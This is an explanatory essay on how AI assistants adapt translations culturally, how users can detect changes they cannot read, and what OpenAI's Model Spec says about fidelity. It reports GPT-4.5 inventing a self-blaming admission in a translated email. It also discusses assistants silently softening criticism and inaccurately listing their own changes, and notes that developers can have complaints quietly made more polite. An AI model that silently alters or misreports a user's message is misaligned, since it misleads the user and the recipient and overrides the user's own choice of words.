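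Both longer prompts clearly beat the plain one on appropriateness, but the gap between the two longer prompts could be due to chance. Only the longest prompt clearly increased willingness to comply. Tenzer and colleagues conclude that a user can get most of the benefit by adding one line about the reader. However, their second prompt also told the model to act as an experienced translator and to be polite, so the experiment can't show which part helped.

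The gains are also modest. The plain translations already scored well, and the full etiquette lesson added only 0.31 points. A manager who forgets to mention the reader's culture will probably not cause serious offense.

A more serious limitation is that the raters never saw the English emails. The best-rated prompt also produced the admission "my failure to check properly", and the raters had no way to know it was invented.

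The phrase follows from the third prompt, which explained that junior staff apologize more often and asked for phrases that convey humility. A user who writes this has asked for humility in general but probably doesn't expect a confession. Tenzer and colleagues counted three self-deprecating phrases in the translations from the third prompt and none in the English. The other two prompts produced one each, so even a plain request can introduce them.

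The email declining an event raises a similar concern. The third prompt told GPT-4.5 that Japanese business communication avoids direct refusals, but the email's purpose is to refuse. Raters judged its tone but were not asked whether the sender would attend. None of the three prompts told the model to keep facts and decisions unchanged, so we don't know whether adding that instruction would have prevented these problems.

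### Controls in current products

Most of the controls in translation products adjust tone. DeepL gives paying users a formality menu with three settings. "Automatic", the default, follows the formality of the source text, while "Formal" and "Informal" override it. According to DeepL, the choice affects pronouns and related words, such as *Sie* or *du* for "you" in German, and Japanese has a separate switch between polite and plain language. The control is fairly predictable because it is narrow, and nothing in DeepL's description suggests that it would soften a criticism or replace a holiday with a local one.

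In *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*, Sheets (2026) announced alternative translations in Google Translate, with tips on when to use each. Users can tap "understand" for an explanation or "ask" for a follow-up question, such as how people say something in a particular country. They can also choose between "Advanced" and "Fast" models, but this doesn't control adaptation. 9to5Google describes it as a choice between accuracy on complex texts and speed.

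Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a hidden translation tool* lists four ready-made requests in OpenAI's ChatGPT Translate: make the translation more fluent, make it more business formal, explain it as if to a child, or write it for an academic audience. All four are requests for a change in style rather than for strict fidelity. Slator's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Translate* reports that choosing one opens the full ChatGPT, where users can ask for further changes in their own words.

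Lara, a translation service from the Italian company Translated, comes closest to offering a strict setting. Lara Translate's *Understanding Translation Styles in Lara* (2026) describes three styles. "Faithful" keeps the original structure and meaning and is meant for manuals and legal documents. "Fluid" aims for natural, readable text, and "Creative" puts impact and emotion ahead of the original wording. But Lara doesn't explain how "Faithful" handles idioms or cultural references, so a translation could keep a sentence's structure and general meaning while still replacing its cultural details.

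Lara also has one control that does forbid changes. Since September 2026, it has left unchanged any passage marked "do not translate" in XLIFF files, a format that professional translators use, according to Lara Translate's *What's New?* (2026). This would keep the word "Thanksgiving" in English, but the control leaves marked text untranslated, so it can't preserve the force of a criticism that has to be translated.

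Developers who build on DeepL can write up to ten custom instructions, each up to 300 characters long, according to DeepL's *Learn how to create effective custom instructions to customize your translation behavior*. DeepL advises developers to state what the translation should do rather than what it shouldn't. "Translate idioms literally" should therefore work better than "don't adapt idioms".

DeepL's rules have no order of priority, and the company warns that a broad rule can override more specific ones. If a developer combined its sample rule for a "friendly, diplomatic tone" with a rule to preserve criticism, the tone rule might well take precedence.

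As of early December 2026, none of these four products appears to offer a setting that forbids adaptation throughout a translation. Users can request a strict translation through written instructions in ChatGPT or DeepL's rules, but they can't be sure the model will comply.

### Two prompts for the same email

Yuan and colleagues found that most models' ordinary translations already resemble the ones they write when told to preserve the meaning. A general request to be faithful may therefore change very little, and a strict prompt should name the things most at risk. For the American manager's email ("I was disappointed by last week's draft. Let's knock this out of the park before Thanksgiving."), it could read:

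> Translate this email into Japanese. Keep every statement as strong as it is in English, including the criticism. Translate the idiom literally and keep the name of the holiday. Include only what the English contains. If Japanese forces a choice, use the most neutral form and note the choice below the translation.

This rules out the softened version and the one that drops the criticism. It also rules out adding "26 November" in brackets, so the colleague may have to look up the deadline.

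"As strong" is ambiguous in the prompt. If Japanese readers find open criticism harsher than Americans do, the same words will have a stronger effect, and the model has to choose between matching the words and matching the effect. It also has to choose how literally to translate the idiom. Baseball is popular in Japan, so "let's hit a home run" would be easy to understand, but the manager might not accept a literal translation.

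A prompt that allows adaptation could set limits like these:

> Translate this email into Japanese for a colleague in Osaka who reports to me. Use the tone of a considerate manager there. You may replace the idiom and give the holiday as a date, 26 November. My colleague must still understand that last week's draft disappointed me. Add no praise, apologies or reasons. List your changes in English.

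The instructions now specify who the reader is and which references the model may change. But what satisfies "must still understand" depends on the colleague, since a mild hint may be clear to one reader but not another.

The ban on praise is also unclear in some cases. Japanese colleagues often open an email with *otsukaresama desu*, a set phrase that acknowledges the other person's hard work. A model could treat the phrase as praise and leave it out, which might seem curt, or include it as an ordinary greeting.

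The usual Japanese way to give a deadline, *made ni*, includes the day itself. "26 November *made ni*" would therefore give the colleague until the end of Thanksgiving, but the manager wanted the work done before the holiday. The manager could avoid this by writing "by 25 November" in the prompt.

The manager could also specify the criticism more exactly, for example by requiring a sentence that says the draft fell short of expectations. That makes the result more predictable but leaves the model less room to phrase the criticism as a manager in Osaka would. Neither Merx and colleagues nor Tenzer and colleagues tested prompts with limits of this kind, so it is still unknown how reliably models follow them.

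## How can users find changes in a translation they cannot read?

An American manager who reads no Japanese and has an assistant translate an email into it cannot compare the translation with the original. Neither can a colleague in Osaka who reads no English and has the same email translated. The usual checks are to translate the text back into a language the user knows or to have software compare the two versions. These checks are fairly good at exposing a wrong date or a missing sentence, but much less reliable at exposing criticism that the translation has made too gentle.

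### What people do without help

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues tested 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. (*Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, 2025). The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. They read four of her messages in Spanish with English translations. For each message, they rated the translation, chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant, and said how confident they were. Then they learned whether they had chosen correctly.

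The first and last translations were accurate. The middle two contained errors, and each visitor saw only one kind:

- clumsy English that didn't affect the choice of picture;
- a wrong meaning that didn't affect it either;
- a wrong meaning that pointed to the wrong picture.

In one message of the last kind, the woman says she stepped on letters and signs from many languages. The translation reads "Write letters and signs of many languages", which fits a wall of sticky notes better than the decorated floor she walked across.

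Only 36 of the visitors were highly proficient in Spanish, while 353 knew some and 63 knew none. The proficient visitors noticed every kind of error, but those with some Spanish noticed only the clumsy English. Those with none didn't reliably notice even that, although native English speakers had spotted it when the researchers tested the material. When a translation pointed to the wrong picture, visitors with little or no Spanish tended to follow it.

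Visitors who knew less Spanish reported less confidence in their choices. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such users rely on bad translations because "they do not know what else to do", not because they believe them. Visitors who had lost points because of a misleading translation were more likely to say they had compared the English with the Spanish, but the comparison didn't help people who couldn't read Spanish.

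The study's design probably exaggerates this reliance. Visitors had to pick a picture, and the translation was almost the only evidence they had, so even those who doubted it could do little better than follow it. Outside the museum, people can ask a friend or put off the decision. On the other hand, the visitors could at least read the translations, while the manager can't read the Japanese and would miss clumsy phrasing as well as errors.

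### Four kinds of feedback

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested whether extra information helps. The 72 participants were fluent in English and knew little or no Spanish. They imagined passing on COVID-19 information to a Spanish-speaking neighbour and decided whether each of 20 Spanish translations was safe to share or needed review by a bilingual person first. Bilingual annotators had already judged that half of the translations needed review.

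Participants judged each translation without help and then again with one of four kinds of feedback:

- error highlights, which are coloured marks on the Spanish words that a scoring model considered wrong;
- a short explanation of the translation's quality, written by the language model Llama 3 70B;
- a back-translation into English by Google Translate;
- a table of questions, with answers taken from the English source and from the back-translation.

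| Feedback | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after | Bad translations caught, after | Decisions changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 10.0% |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 68.1% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.2% | 7.2% |
| Questions and answers | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68.7% | 7.8% |

The gain from error highlights could be due to chance. Back-translation and the question table improved decisions by about the same amount, and the question table group finished highest partly because it had started higher. Each group had only 18 people. No group looked a second time without feedback, so some of the improvement may come from thinking again.

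The fourth column matters most to anyone worried about a bad translation, because it shows how often participants approved translations that needed review. Without feedback, they approved about half. They still approved 31% with the question table and 38% with back-translation.

The highlights marked words in Spanish, so participants could see that something was wrong but not what, as two of them pointed out. Participants found the written explanations as helpful as back-translation, but they abandoned correct decisions nearly twice as often after reading an explanation. With a back-translation, users compare two English texts themselves instead of accepting or rejecting an explanation's verdict.

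### Back-translation

Anyone with two translation programs can do a back-translation.

1. Copy the translation on its own, without the source text.
2. Paste it into a different program, or at least a new conversation, and ask for a literal translation into the original language.
3. Compare the result with the source sentence by sentence, looking for statements that have appeared, vanished or changed in strength.

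Back-translation has a mixed record. According to Ki and colleagues, a 2021 study found that it made users more confident without making their decisions more accurate, while a 2023 study found that it helped physicians catch critical errors better than automatic quality scores did.

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, make the strongest recent case for round-trip translation. They had six versions of leading open models translate English passages into seven languages and back. Ranking the models by the share of passages that came back in good condition gave almost the same order as user rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They also tried sentences chosen to defeat the method, with idioms, ambiguous words and sudden changes of register. Models told to translate faithfully usually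 reproduced awkward phrasing instead of tidying it up on the way back.

That is good evidence that round trips can rank models, but the manager needs to judge one email. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) reports earlier research in which round-trip scores matched human ratings well for whole systems but only weakly for single sentences. Skorobogat and colleagues themselves list wrong formality, mismatched register and missing cultural nuance among the faults that can disappear when a translation is turned back into English.

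This can happen when two bad translations cancel out. A program that translates an idiom word for word may produce nonsense in the other language, and translating that nonsense back word for word then restores the original perfectly. Oksanen notes that early researchers saw this with "tit for tat".

A back-translator can also hide an error by correcting it. Oksanen planted errors in farm-machinery manuals in 24 languages and had a small model, EuroLLM-1.7B, translate them back into English. Some of the errors weakened an obligation from "must" to "should" or "may". The unmodified model's translations revealed 94% of these weakened obligations, but after Oksanen trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer, they revealed only 30%. For example, Oksanen changed an Estonian sentence to mean that used oil *should* be collected, and the trained model translated it as "must be collected"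 because it had learned the usual wording of such manuals. The model's scores on standard measures of translation quality also rose after the training, so a manufacturer choosing by those scores would have picked the version that hid more errors.

A general assistant is more like the unmodified model, so the 94% figure is more relevant for most users, though it comes from the formulaic sentences of a manual. The 30% figure shows the risk of using a back-translator that already has information about what the text should say. An assistant that translates its own work back in the same conversation still has access to the original, which could have a similar effect. Oksanen didn't test this, but users can easily start a new conversation for the back-translation.

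### The manager's email, there and back

Suppose an assistant translates the manager's email freely, and a second program translates the Japanese back.

| English email | Meaning of the Japanese | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| I was disappointed by last week's draft. | Last week's draft was *mō ippo* ("one more step"). | Last week's draft fell short. |
| Let's knock this out of the park | Let's do a brilliant job on this | Let's do a brilliant job on this |
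| before Thanksgiving. | before Labour Thanksgiving Day. | before Labor Thanksgiving Day. |

The manager immediately notices the unfamiliar holiday name, looks it up, and finds that it is a different holiday with an earlier date. The missing baseball idiom is just as easy to notice, but it probably doesn't matter.

The softened criticism doesn't show up in the translation back into English. *Mō ippo* is what a teacher might write on decent homework, and it suggests the draft was nearly good enough. "Fell short" is a defensible English translation, but it sounds much closer to the disappointment the manager expressed. The manager corrects the holiday, feels reassured about the rest, and sends the email with the criticism still softened.

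The visible difference between a translation that keeps an implied meaning and one that loses it can be small. The scoring instructions in *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, include an invented example in which a speaker says he isn't calling a man a liar, but the man's figures don't quite match the source documents. A translation that reads "I'm not formally accusing him of lying, but the figures don't match" gets full marks for keeping the implied accusation. One that reads "I'm not saying he lied; the figures just don't match" gets three out of five for losing it. Many careful readers would need to look twice to see the difference, and some would dispute it.

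Back-translation can also raise a false alarm. A Japanese colleague may recognize "There may be a few places we could still improve" as criticism, but the manager, reading it in English, could conclude that the assistant had removed the criticism and insist on wording the colleague would find harsh. A back-translation can give the manager a rough idea of the words, but not of how strongly the colleague will take them.

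Additions are easier to spot. GPT-4.5 added "my failure to check properly" when it translated the English email that Tenzer and colleagues tested, and a literal back-translation would probably have revealed the addition.

### "Can I find the car?"

A back-translation influenced how a court in Kansas viewed a police search. On 21 September 2017, state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora because his car's registration was suspended. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and Wolting spoke no Spanish, so Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen. Wolting testified that he asked either "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" and that Cruz-Zamora said yes. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

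In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had to decide whether Cruz-Zamora had consented to a car search that an officer, Wolting, requested through Google Translate. Sara Gardner, a professional interpreter, explained that Google Translate turned "Can I search the car" into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", and translated that back as "Can I find the car". She called the Spanish literally correct but said it wasn't the question Wolting meant to ask. *Buscar* normally means to look for something, and the usual verb for searching a car is *registrar*. The odd English pointed to a real fault, which Wolting could have found at the roadside in a few seconds by translating the Spanish back.

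He had instead judged the translations by Cruz-Zamora's replies, which he testified seemed "appropriate" except for a few questions that he had to rephrase. Most people would do the same, but a reply can fit a question that the other person has only guessed at. Gardner counted nine occasions on which Cruz-Zamora said he didn't understand.

The government argued that someone who speaks no Spanish could never tell if a translation was accurate, whether it came from software or a person. Judge Carlos Murguia did not accept that this excused the search. He thought it might be reasonable to use Google Translate for basic information such as a name, but not to obtain consent to a search, especially when an officer has more reliable options. He found the government hadn't shown that consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and excluded the drugs from evidence.

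The ruling rests on more than the back-translation. Nobody had recorded what Wolting typed or what appeared on his screen, so the Spanish sentence discussed in court is a reconstruction. The judge couldn't tell which question Cruz-Zamora had answered when he said "Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." A translation can be checked later only if someone has saved both texts.

An appeals court in Pennsylvania reached the same result in 2021, in a case involving a driver named Vismani Canales Carmenates. According to *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, on the interpreters' blog rpstranslations (2026), the trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his car but didn't use them. For a question that police ask every day, a form someone has already checked is better than any test of a new translation.

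### Quality estimation

Quality estimation scores a translation without comparing it to a human one. Developers train a model on translations that people have rated, and the model then scores a new translation using only that translation and its source text. Some versions also mark possible errors, as XCOMET did for the highlights in the experiment by Ki and colleagues. Quality estimation is fast enough to check thousands of sentences, and the user doesn't need to know either language.

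Automatic scores can be badly wrong about cultural meaning. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic scores with human ratings of 1,444 English translations of Chinese social media posts. In one post, a speaker asks how much something cost, using the word for "metre" as slang for money. A translation containing "how many meters of this did you buy?" scored 0.88 out of 1 on the XCOMET metric.

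XCOMET gave a high score to a poor translation in 29% of all cases. About half of the translations in the collection were poor by design, so XCOMET gave high scores to nearly three in five of the poor ones. Cultural errors made up 26% of the collection but 47% of the cases where a poor translation scored high. On average, translations with severe errors scored higher (0.74) than error-free ones (0.57).

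According to Qiu and colleagues, the scores are higher for literal translations because the models learned from ordinary text, where staying close to the source usually means accuracy. Slang is close to the worst case for such models, so they would probably do better on business emails.

*From Words to Worlds* found a similar problem with several older measures, most of which also compare a translation with a human one. Their scores were only weakly related to whether a translation had conveyed a cultural expression correctly. Some translations scored well even though they left out the cultural meaning, and some accurate paraphrases scored badly.

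A user who gets a low score therefore can't tell whether the translator made a mistake or found a good equivalent for an idiom, and a high score doesn't show that the slang is right.

### Questions and answers

The question table in the experiment by Ki and colleagues works in four steps.

1. A language model breaks the source text into single facts and writes a question about each.
2. It answers the questions from the source text.
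3. It answers them again from a back-translation.
4. The user looks for answers that differ.

This directs the user's attention to particular facts, which may be why participants given the table did so well. But it relies on a back-translation, so the table will miss anything the back-translator repairs or hides. It also shows only changes that the questions cover, and the average text in the experiment had fewer than three questions.

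The wording of a question can also hide a change. For the manager's email, a model might ask "What was the manager disappointed by?" The answer from the English is "last week's draft". If the Japanese translates back as "There may be a few places in last week's draft that we could still improve", a model may well give the same answer, because the question includes the disappointment. "What did the manager think of last week's draft?" would expose the difference because it doesn't mention disappointment.

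Users can write such questions themselves and ask a model that has been given only the translation. The manager might ask what the writer thinks of the draft, what the colleague should do now, and by what date. This tests what a reader would understand from the message, which comparing the wording can't do. However, the model may read polite Japanese more or less critically than a person in Osaka would.

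### A second model as reviewer

A user can also give both texts to another model and ask what differs. This avoids back-translation because the model reads the Japanese directly.

Oksanen trained the same small model to do this with the manuals. It had to answer "Same meaning", or "Check" with a description of the difference. Before training, it flagged 19% of the planted errors and about the same share of unmodified text. When Oksanen added three worked examples to the prompt, it flagged nearly everything. After training, it caught 91% of the planted errors, including 96% of the weakened obligations, which the trained back-translator had mostly hidden.

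The trained checker did much worse on real text. It flagged 20 of 500 unmodified Finnish passages, and Oksanen read those 20 and found a real difference in only one. In ten of the others, the checker had wrongly treated *tulee*, a normal Finnish way of stating an obligation, as "should". In nine, it reported a missing "not" where the Finnish expressed the same prohibition in another way. Good translators often restructure sentences, and a checker trained on planted errors can mistake this for a change of meaning.

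It also missed every case where a tightening torque in newton metres (Nm) had become a force in newtons (N). A simple program that compares numbers and units caught every planted error of that kind, though it also flagged harmless differences such as a new thousands separator. Users can do a rough version of this check by eye. Even someone who reads no Japanese can see whether "26" appears in an email that should mention 26 November.

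Current assistants are far larger than Oksanen's model and should make better reviewers, but cultural judgement is still hard for large models. Qiu and colleagues asked several models to rate translations of the social media posts on a scale of 0 to 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human annotators' ratings 46% of the time and GPT-5.5 matched them 37% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

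Telling the reviewer what to look for seems to help. A small model's agreement with the annotators rose from 32% to 44% when it received short notes on the slang or idiom in each post. However, the model that wrote such notes for the training data had seen the human ratings. If the test notes were written the same way, they may have revealed part of the answer. Yuan and colleagues found that model judges also agreed better with people when given a professional translation for comparison, but a user who already has one doesn't need the check.

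A manager should therefore ask the reviewer a specific question, such as "Does the Japanese say that the manager was disappointed, and how strongly?" The reviewer can check the text for this, whereas "Is this translation good?" invites a general compliment.

### Asking the assistant to list its own changes

The easiest check is to ask the assistant that made the translation what it changed, which takes one extra sentence in the prompt. A useful list gives the original phrase, the new phrase with a literal gloss, and the reason for the change. Other checks can detect a change without explaining it. For example, a back-translation may show that "Thanksgiving" has become "26 November", but the list can also include the assistant's reason, which is that the reader might not know the holiday.

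No known study has tested whether such lists are complete. To test this, bilingual people would need to mark every change in a set of translations and then compare their marks with the assistant's lists.

The closest evidence comes from Oksanen's checker, which described each difference it found. When it correctly flagged a changed unit, it quoted the values correctly only 39% to 74% of the time, depending on the training run. For words replaced by their opposites, the figure was 92% to 99%. A model can evidently detect a change and still describe it incorrectly. But this was a small model describing errors Oksanen had planted, so the results are weak evidence of how well a large assistant describes its own choices.

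The list still seems likely to omit some changes. A model that has misread a word is unlikely to list the result as a change. A model that treats mild criticism as normal in Japanese may classify its softened sentence as a plain translation. The list would then include the replaced holiday, which the manager could have found another way, but omit the softened criticism. An assistant could also list a change it didn't make.

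Asking for a literal gloss of every sentence is safer than asking for a list of changes, because the assistant doesn't have to decide what counts as a change. If a sentence has no gloss, the user can see the gap. Agencies that sell advertising copy often supply something similar to clients who can't read the new slogan. The assistant that made the translation also writes the gloss, so the gloss needs checking against a second program if the message is important.

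### How many warnings are real?

Even a fairly good checker produces mostly false alarms when changes are rare. Suppose a translation has 200 sentences, and the translator has altered the meaning or tone of 8. If a checker catches 70% of the altered sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it will flag about 25 sentences, of which about 19 are false alarms.

| | Altered | Not altered | Total |
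|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5.6 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Not flagged | 2.4 | 172.8 | 175.2 |
| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

The checker flags about 25 of the 200 sentences, but fewer than 6 of these warnings are correct, and it misses 2 or 3 altered sentences. A bilingual colleague could save time by reading only the flagged sentences. A user without such a colleague cannot tell which warnings are correct.

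These figures are invented, but *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports similar ones. The researchers took 3,000 English translations of texts in Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture, and had them translated back into Pali. They ranked the English translations by how much of the original wording survived. The lowest-ranked fifth contained 67% of the major errors, and about 23% of the translations in that fifth had a major error. The researchers deliberately included many risky passages, so the method might do worse on an ordinary selection.

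Running a second check is of limited help because different checks tend to catch the same errors. In the Pali study, another score, which didn't use back-translation, caught 71% of the major errors. Together, the two scores caught about 76%, but would have caught about 90% if they had been unrelated.

The illustrative figures also overstate the checker's accuracy if the changes are subtle. If it catches only 30% of softened sentences and wrongly flags as many other sentences as before, the user gets about 22 warnings, of which two or three are real, and five or six altered sentences go unnoticed.

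### Why a deliberate adaptation can pass

Researchers have mostly tested these checks on errors that are wrong in any context. Oksanen planted changed numbers, missing negations and weakened obligations. Most of the bad translations in the experiment by Ki and colleagues had an altered or missing fact. None of these tests measured how often a check finds a criticism that a translator has made more tactful. Such a sentence has few of the usual signs of error, because it is grammatical, on topic and something a considerate person might have written.

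Scores based on closeness to the source would probably flag the wrong adaptations, because they mark down paraphrase even when it preserves the meaning. Replacing an idiom changes nearly every word but often nothing important. If a translator turns "disappointed" into "a little disappointed", the wording barely changes, but a colleague who reads the softer version may worry much less about their draft.

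Some scoring systems reward adaptation. Yuan and colleagues had a model rate translations on five qualities, including fidelity and cultural adaptation, and averaged the results. That makes sense for a novel, but in the manager's email, a softened sentence could lose points for fidelity and regain them for suiting a Japanese reader. Separate scores for meaning and tone, like those Merx and colleagues used, would at least show this trade-off.

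A checker also can't determine from the two texts alone which changes the user allowed. Oksanen makes this point about manuals, where a translator may have deliberately added a sentence after feedback from local customers. Similarly, whether "26 November" is a welcome clarification or an unrequested change depends on whether the manager permitted it or asked for a strict translation. A user can give the checker the original instructions along with both texts, and ask for every difference that the instructions don't permit.

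## What do AI developers tell their assistants to do?

Some AI companies publish the rules they train their models to follow. OpenAI explicitly mentions translation in its Model Spec and tells its models to change only what the user asked them to change in a text. Anthropic relies more on the general principles in its constitution for Claude. Both companies make it fairly clear that an assistant shouldn't secretly soften an insult. They give much less guidance on a reference such as Thanksgiving, where a translator may have to choose between keeping the word and keeping the information it conveys.

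### The Model Spec and its revisions

OpenAI revises the Model Spec every few months. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update mainly about teenagers and questions based on false premises. A much larger rewrite followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the five values that now organize the rules: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its rules about style.

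In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the Model Spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), which gives detailed rules for translating a user's text, is therefore still a useful guide to the company's approach, though individual sentences may have changed.

The rules also describe what OpenAI wants, which isn't always what its models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as partly a target. Guo and Wolfe (2026) call it a "north star" and have released tests of how well models follow it. OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October 2026 version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

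### Changing only what the user asked to change

The most relevant rule in the 2025 edition is "Avoid overstepping". When a user asks the assistant to transform a text, for example by translating it, the assistant "should not change any aspects of the text" unless the user or the developer (the company or person who built the app) asks it to. In a conversation, it may suggest a change to the user. If a developer asks for "just the translation" so that another program can use it, the assistant should leave out any comments.

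OpenAI illustrates the rule with computer code. A user asks the assistant to label the types of value in a short program that finds the smallest number in a list. The program has a bug. It starts from zero, so it returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. The assistant should add the labels without fixing the bug and, in a conversation, point out the bug and suggest a fix. It should also change "0" to "0.0", because the new labels require a decimal number, and tell the user about the change.

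In translation, the bug is like "Thanksgiving" in an email to Osaka, which is correct but may not work for the reader. By this analogy, the assistant should keep the word and warn the user. Australia's code for professional translators similarly tells them to alert clients to wording that would defeat a text's purpose. The change to "0.0" is like choosing a polite form of address in Japanese, where the task itself forces a choice.

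The rule is harder to apply to translation than to code, because a translator changes every word. "Aspects" must therefore mean things like content, tone and references, and a translator sometimes can't keep them all. The rule doesn't specify which to preserve when, for example, translating a criticism literally would make it harsher or milder.

OpenAI's rule on accents in voice conversations comes closer to cultural adaptation. If a user asks for a different language or way of speaking, the assistant should not also change the content, style or vocabulary of its answer. In one example, a user asks the assistant to give facts about Mount Everest in a Nepalese accent. The good answer gives the mountain's height, while the bad one adds "my friend" and a mention of brave sherpas. In another bad answer, the assistant is asked to explain cloud computing in a Mexican accent and describes a tortilla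 factory in the cloud. OpenAI criticizes that answer for adding stereotypical associations.

This rule covers the assistant's own speech, and was part of the guidance on voice and style that OpenAI has since cut back. Still, the tortilla factory is the same kind of mistake as moving an egg hunt from Easter to Eid, which models did when adapting mathematics problems. The examples suggest that OpenAI doesn't think a change of language justifies adding local colour.

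### The letter and the spirit of a request

Under a separate rule in the 2025 edition, the assistant should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and take account of what users, developers, third parties and OpenAI would plausibly want. But it must never pursue goals that its instructions don't state or logically require. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for example, the assistant can suggest how to approach the colleague but must not send a message on its own initiative.

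People on either side of the argument about softening could cite this rule. Those who favour adaptation might say that the American manager obviously wants a better draft and a good relationship with the colleague in Osaka, and that blunt Japanese would make both less likely. A defender of fidelity might answer that the manager chose the word "disappointed" and asked only for a translation.

The October 2026 version gives more support to fidelity. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI's example is a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. An assistant that softens the email while translating it, without telling the user, is treating its prediction that way.

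Other additions seem to favour adaptation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new default of following relevant social norms, and says that "care" includes following professional norms. These norms could conflict for the manager's email, since indirect criticism is a social norm in many Japanese offices, while professional codes for interpreters commonly forbid softening the message. The report doesn't specify which should take priority.

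The new version also has several pages on using context, such as earlier conversations and memories. According to Mowshowitz's summary, GPT should use what it knows to adjust its response, silently or naturally where possible, without overriding the details of the request. This would help ChatGPT choose a suitable greeting if it remembered that the colleague was senior. But if ChatGPT also weakened the criticism for that reason, the manager wouldn't learn of the change. The instruction not to override the request should prevent this, but only if the model recognizes the strength of the criticism as part of the request.

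Mowshowitz's main new complaint is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An angry email is a fairly easy case, because the assistant can ask the user about it. A phrase that is mild in one language and harsh in another is harder, because the assistant may not notice there is anything to ask.

### Translating offensive or dangerous text

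In the 2025 edition, OpenAI tells the assistant to translate text the user supplies, even if the assistant would normally have to refuse to write it. The company reasons that translation adds little risk because the user already has the text, and that much simpler tools could translate it anyway. It also mentions legitimate uses such as content moderation.

In the example, a user asks how to say "is weed legal here? where can i get it?" in German. The good answer is "Ist Gras hier legal? Wo kann ich es bekommen?", with no warning about drugs, and a refusal counts as a violation. *Gras* is slang for cannabis, as "weed" is, so the translation keeps the register as well as the meaning.

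The permission has limits.

- It never covers sexual content involving minors.
- It covers only text that the user includes directly. The assistant may not use a link or a title to fetch forbidden material and then translate it.
- The assistant must not add forbidden content, fill in missing parts or correct instructions for causing harm.

The last limit rules out some help that a human translator might normally give, such as clearing up an ambiguity. If a text contains a vague recipe for an explosive, the translation has to be just as vague.

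Slurs and insults fall under OpenAI's rules on sensitive content, so the permission to translate applies to them. That permission and the rule against unrequested changes together imply that ChatGPT should translate a slur without softening it. Some of OpenAI's older models did not do this. GPT-3.5, for example, returned blanks for sentences its filter blocked.

Secretly toning down a threat in translation would also break OpenAI's rule on honesty. By default, the assistant must not mislead users or third parties, either by saying something untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. OpenAI rules out even white lies told to make someone feel better. The assistant must also be open about anything it does that a reasonable user would find surprising or consequential.

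OpenAI also ranks refusing to answer above lying by omission. This ranking comes from a passage on confidential information, but if it also applied to translation, openly refusing to translate a threat would be better than secretly softening it.

OpenAI lets developers override the rules on honesty and on unrequested changes. Suppose a company runs a support service in which customers write in one language and staff read another. If the company instructs the model to make complaints more polite, the model will probably do so, and the customers may never find out. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some forms of deception, but they apply to the company, and a customer wouldn't learn from them that the wording had changed.

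### Localized versions of ChatGPT

The Model Spec also tells the assistant to take an objective point of view by default. It should present facts reliably, describe significant views fairly and avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting directly or citing a source. This makes sense for the assistant's own answers, but if the assistant applied it to a translation, it might change an author's "terrorist" to "militant" to sound balanced. The exception for quotation suggests that it is better to treat a translation as a report of somebody else's words.

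OpenAI relied on the rule about objectivity when it explained how it would adapt ChatGPT for particular countries. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) says that few countries can build leading models themselves and that many governments want versions that suit their own languages, laws and cultural norms. OpenAI was already testing a version for students in Estonia that incorporated the local curriculum and teaching methods.

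Under this policy, localization may affect ChatGPT's language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify anything it adds because of the law.

The United Arab Emirates could be a harder test of the policy than Estonia. Early in 2026 the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, on a version of ChatGPT for the country that would use the local dialect and might restrict some content. The policy allows the dialect because it is a change of language. It would allow restrictions only if the law required them and ChatGPT disclosed them each time.

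The policy lets a localized assistant vary the tone of its own answers. That permission shouldn't extend to texts that users ask it to translate, because their authors chose the tone. An Estonian student who asks ChatGPT to translate an angry American newspaper column needs to know that the column is angry, whatever tone ChatGPT uses with students.

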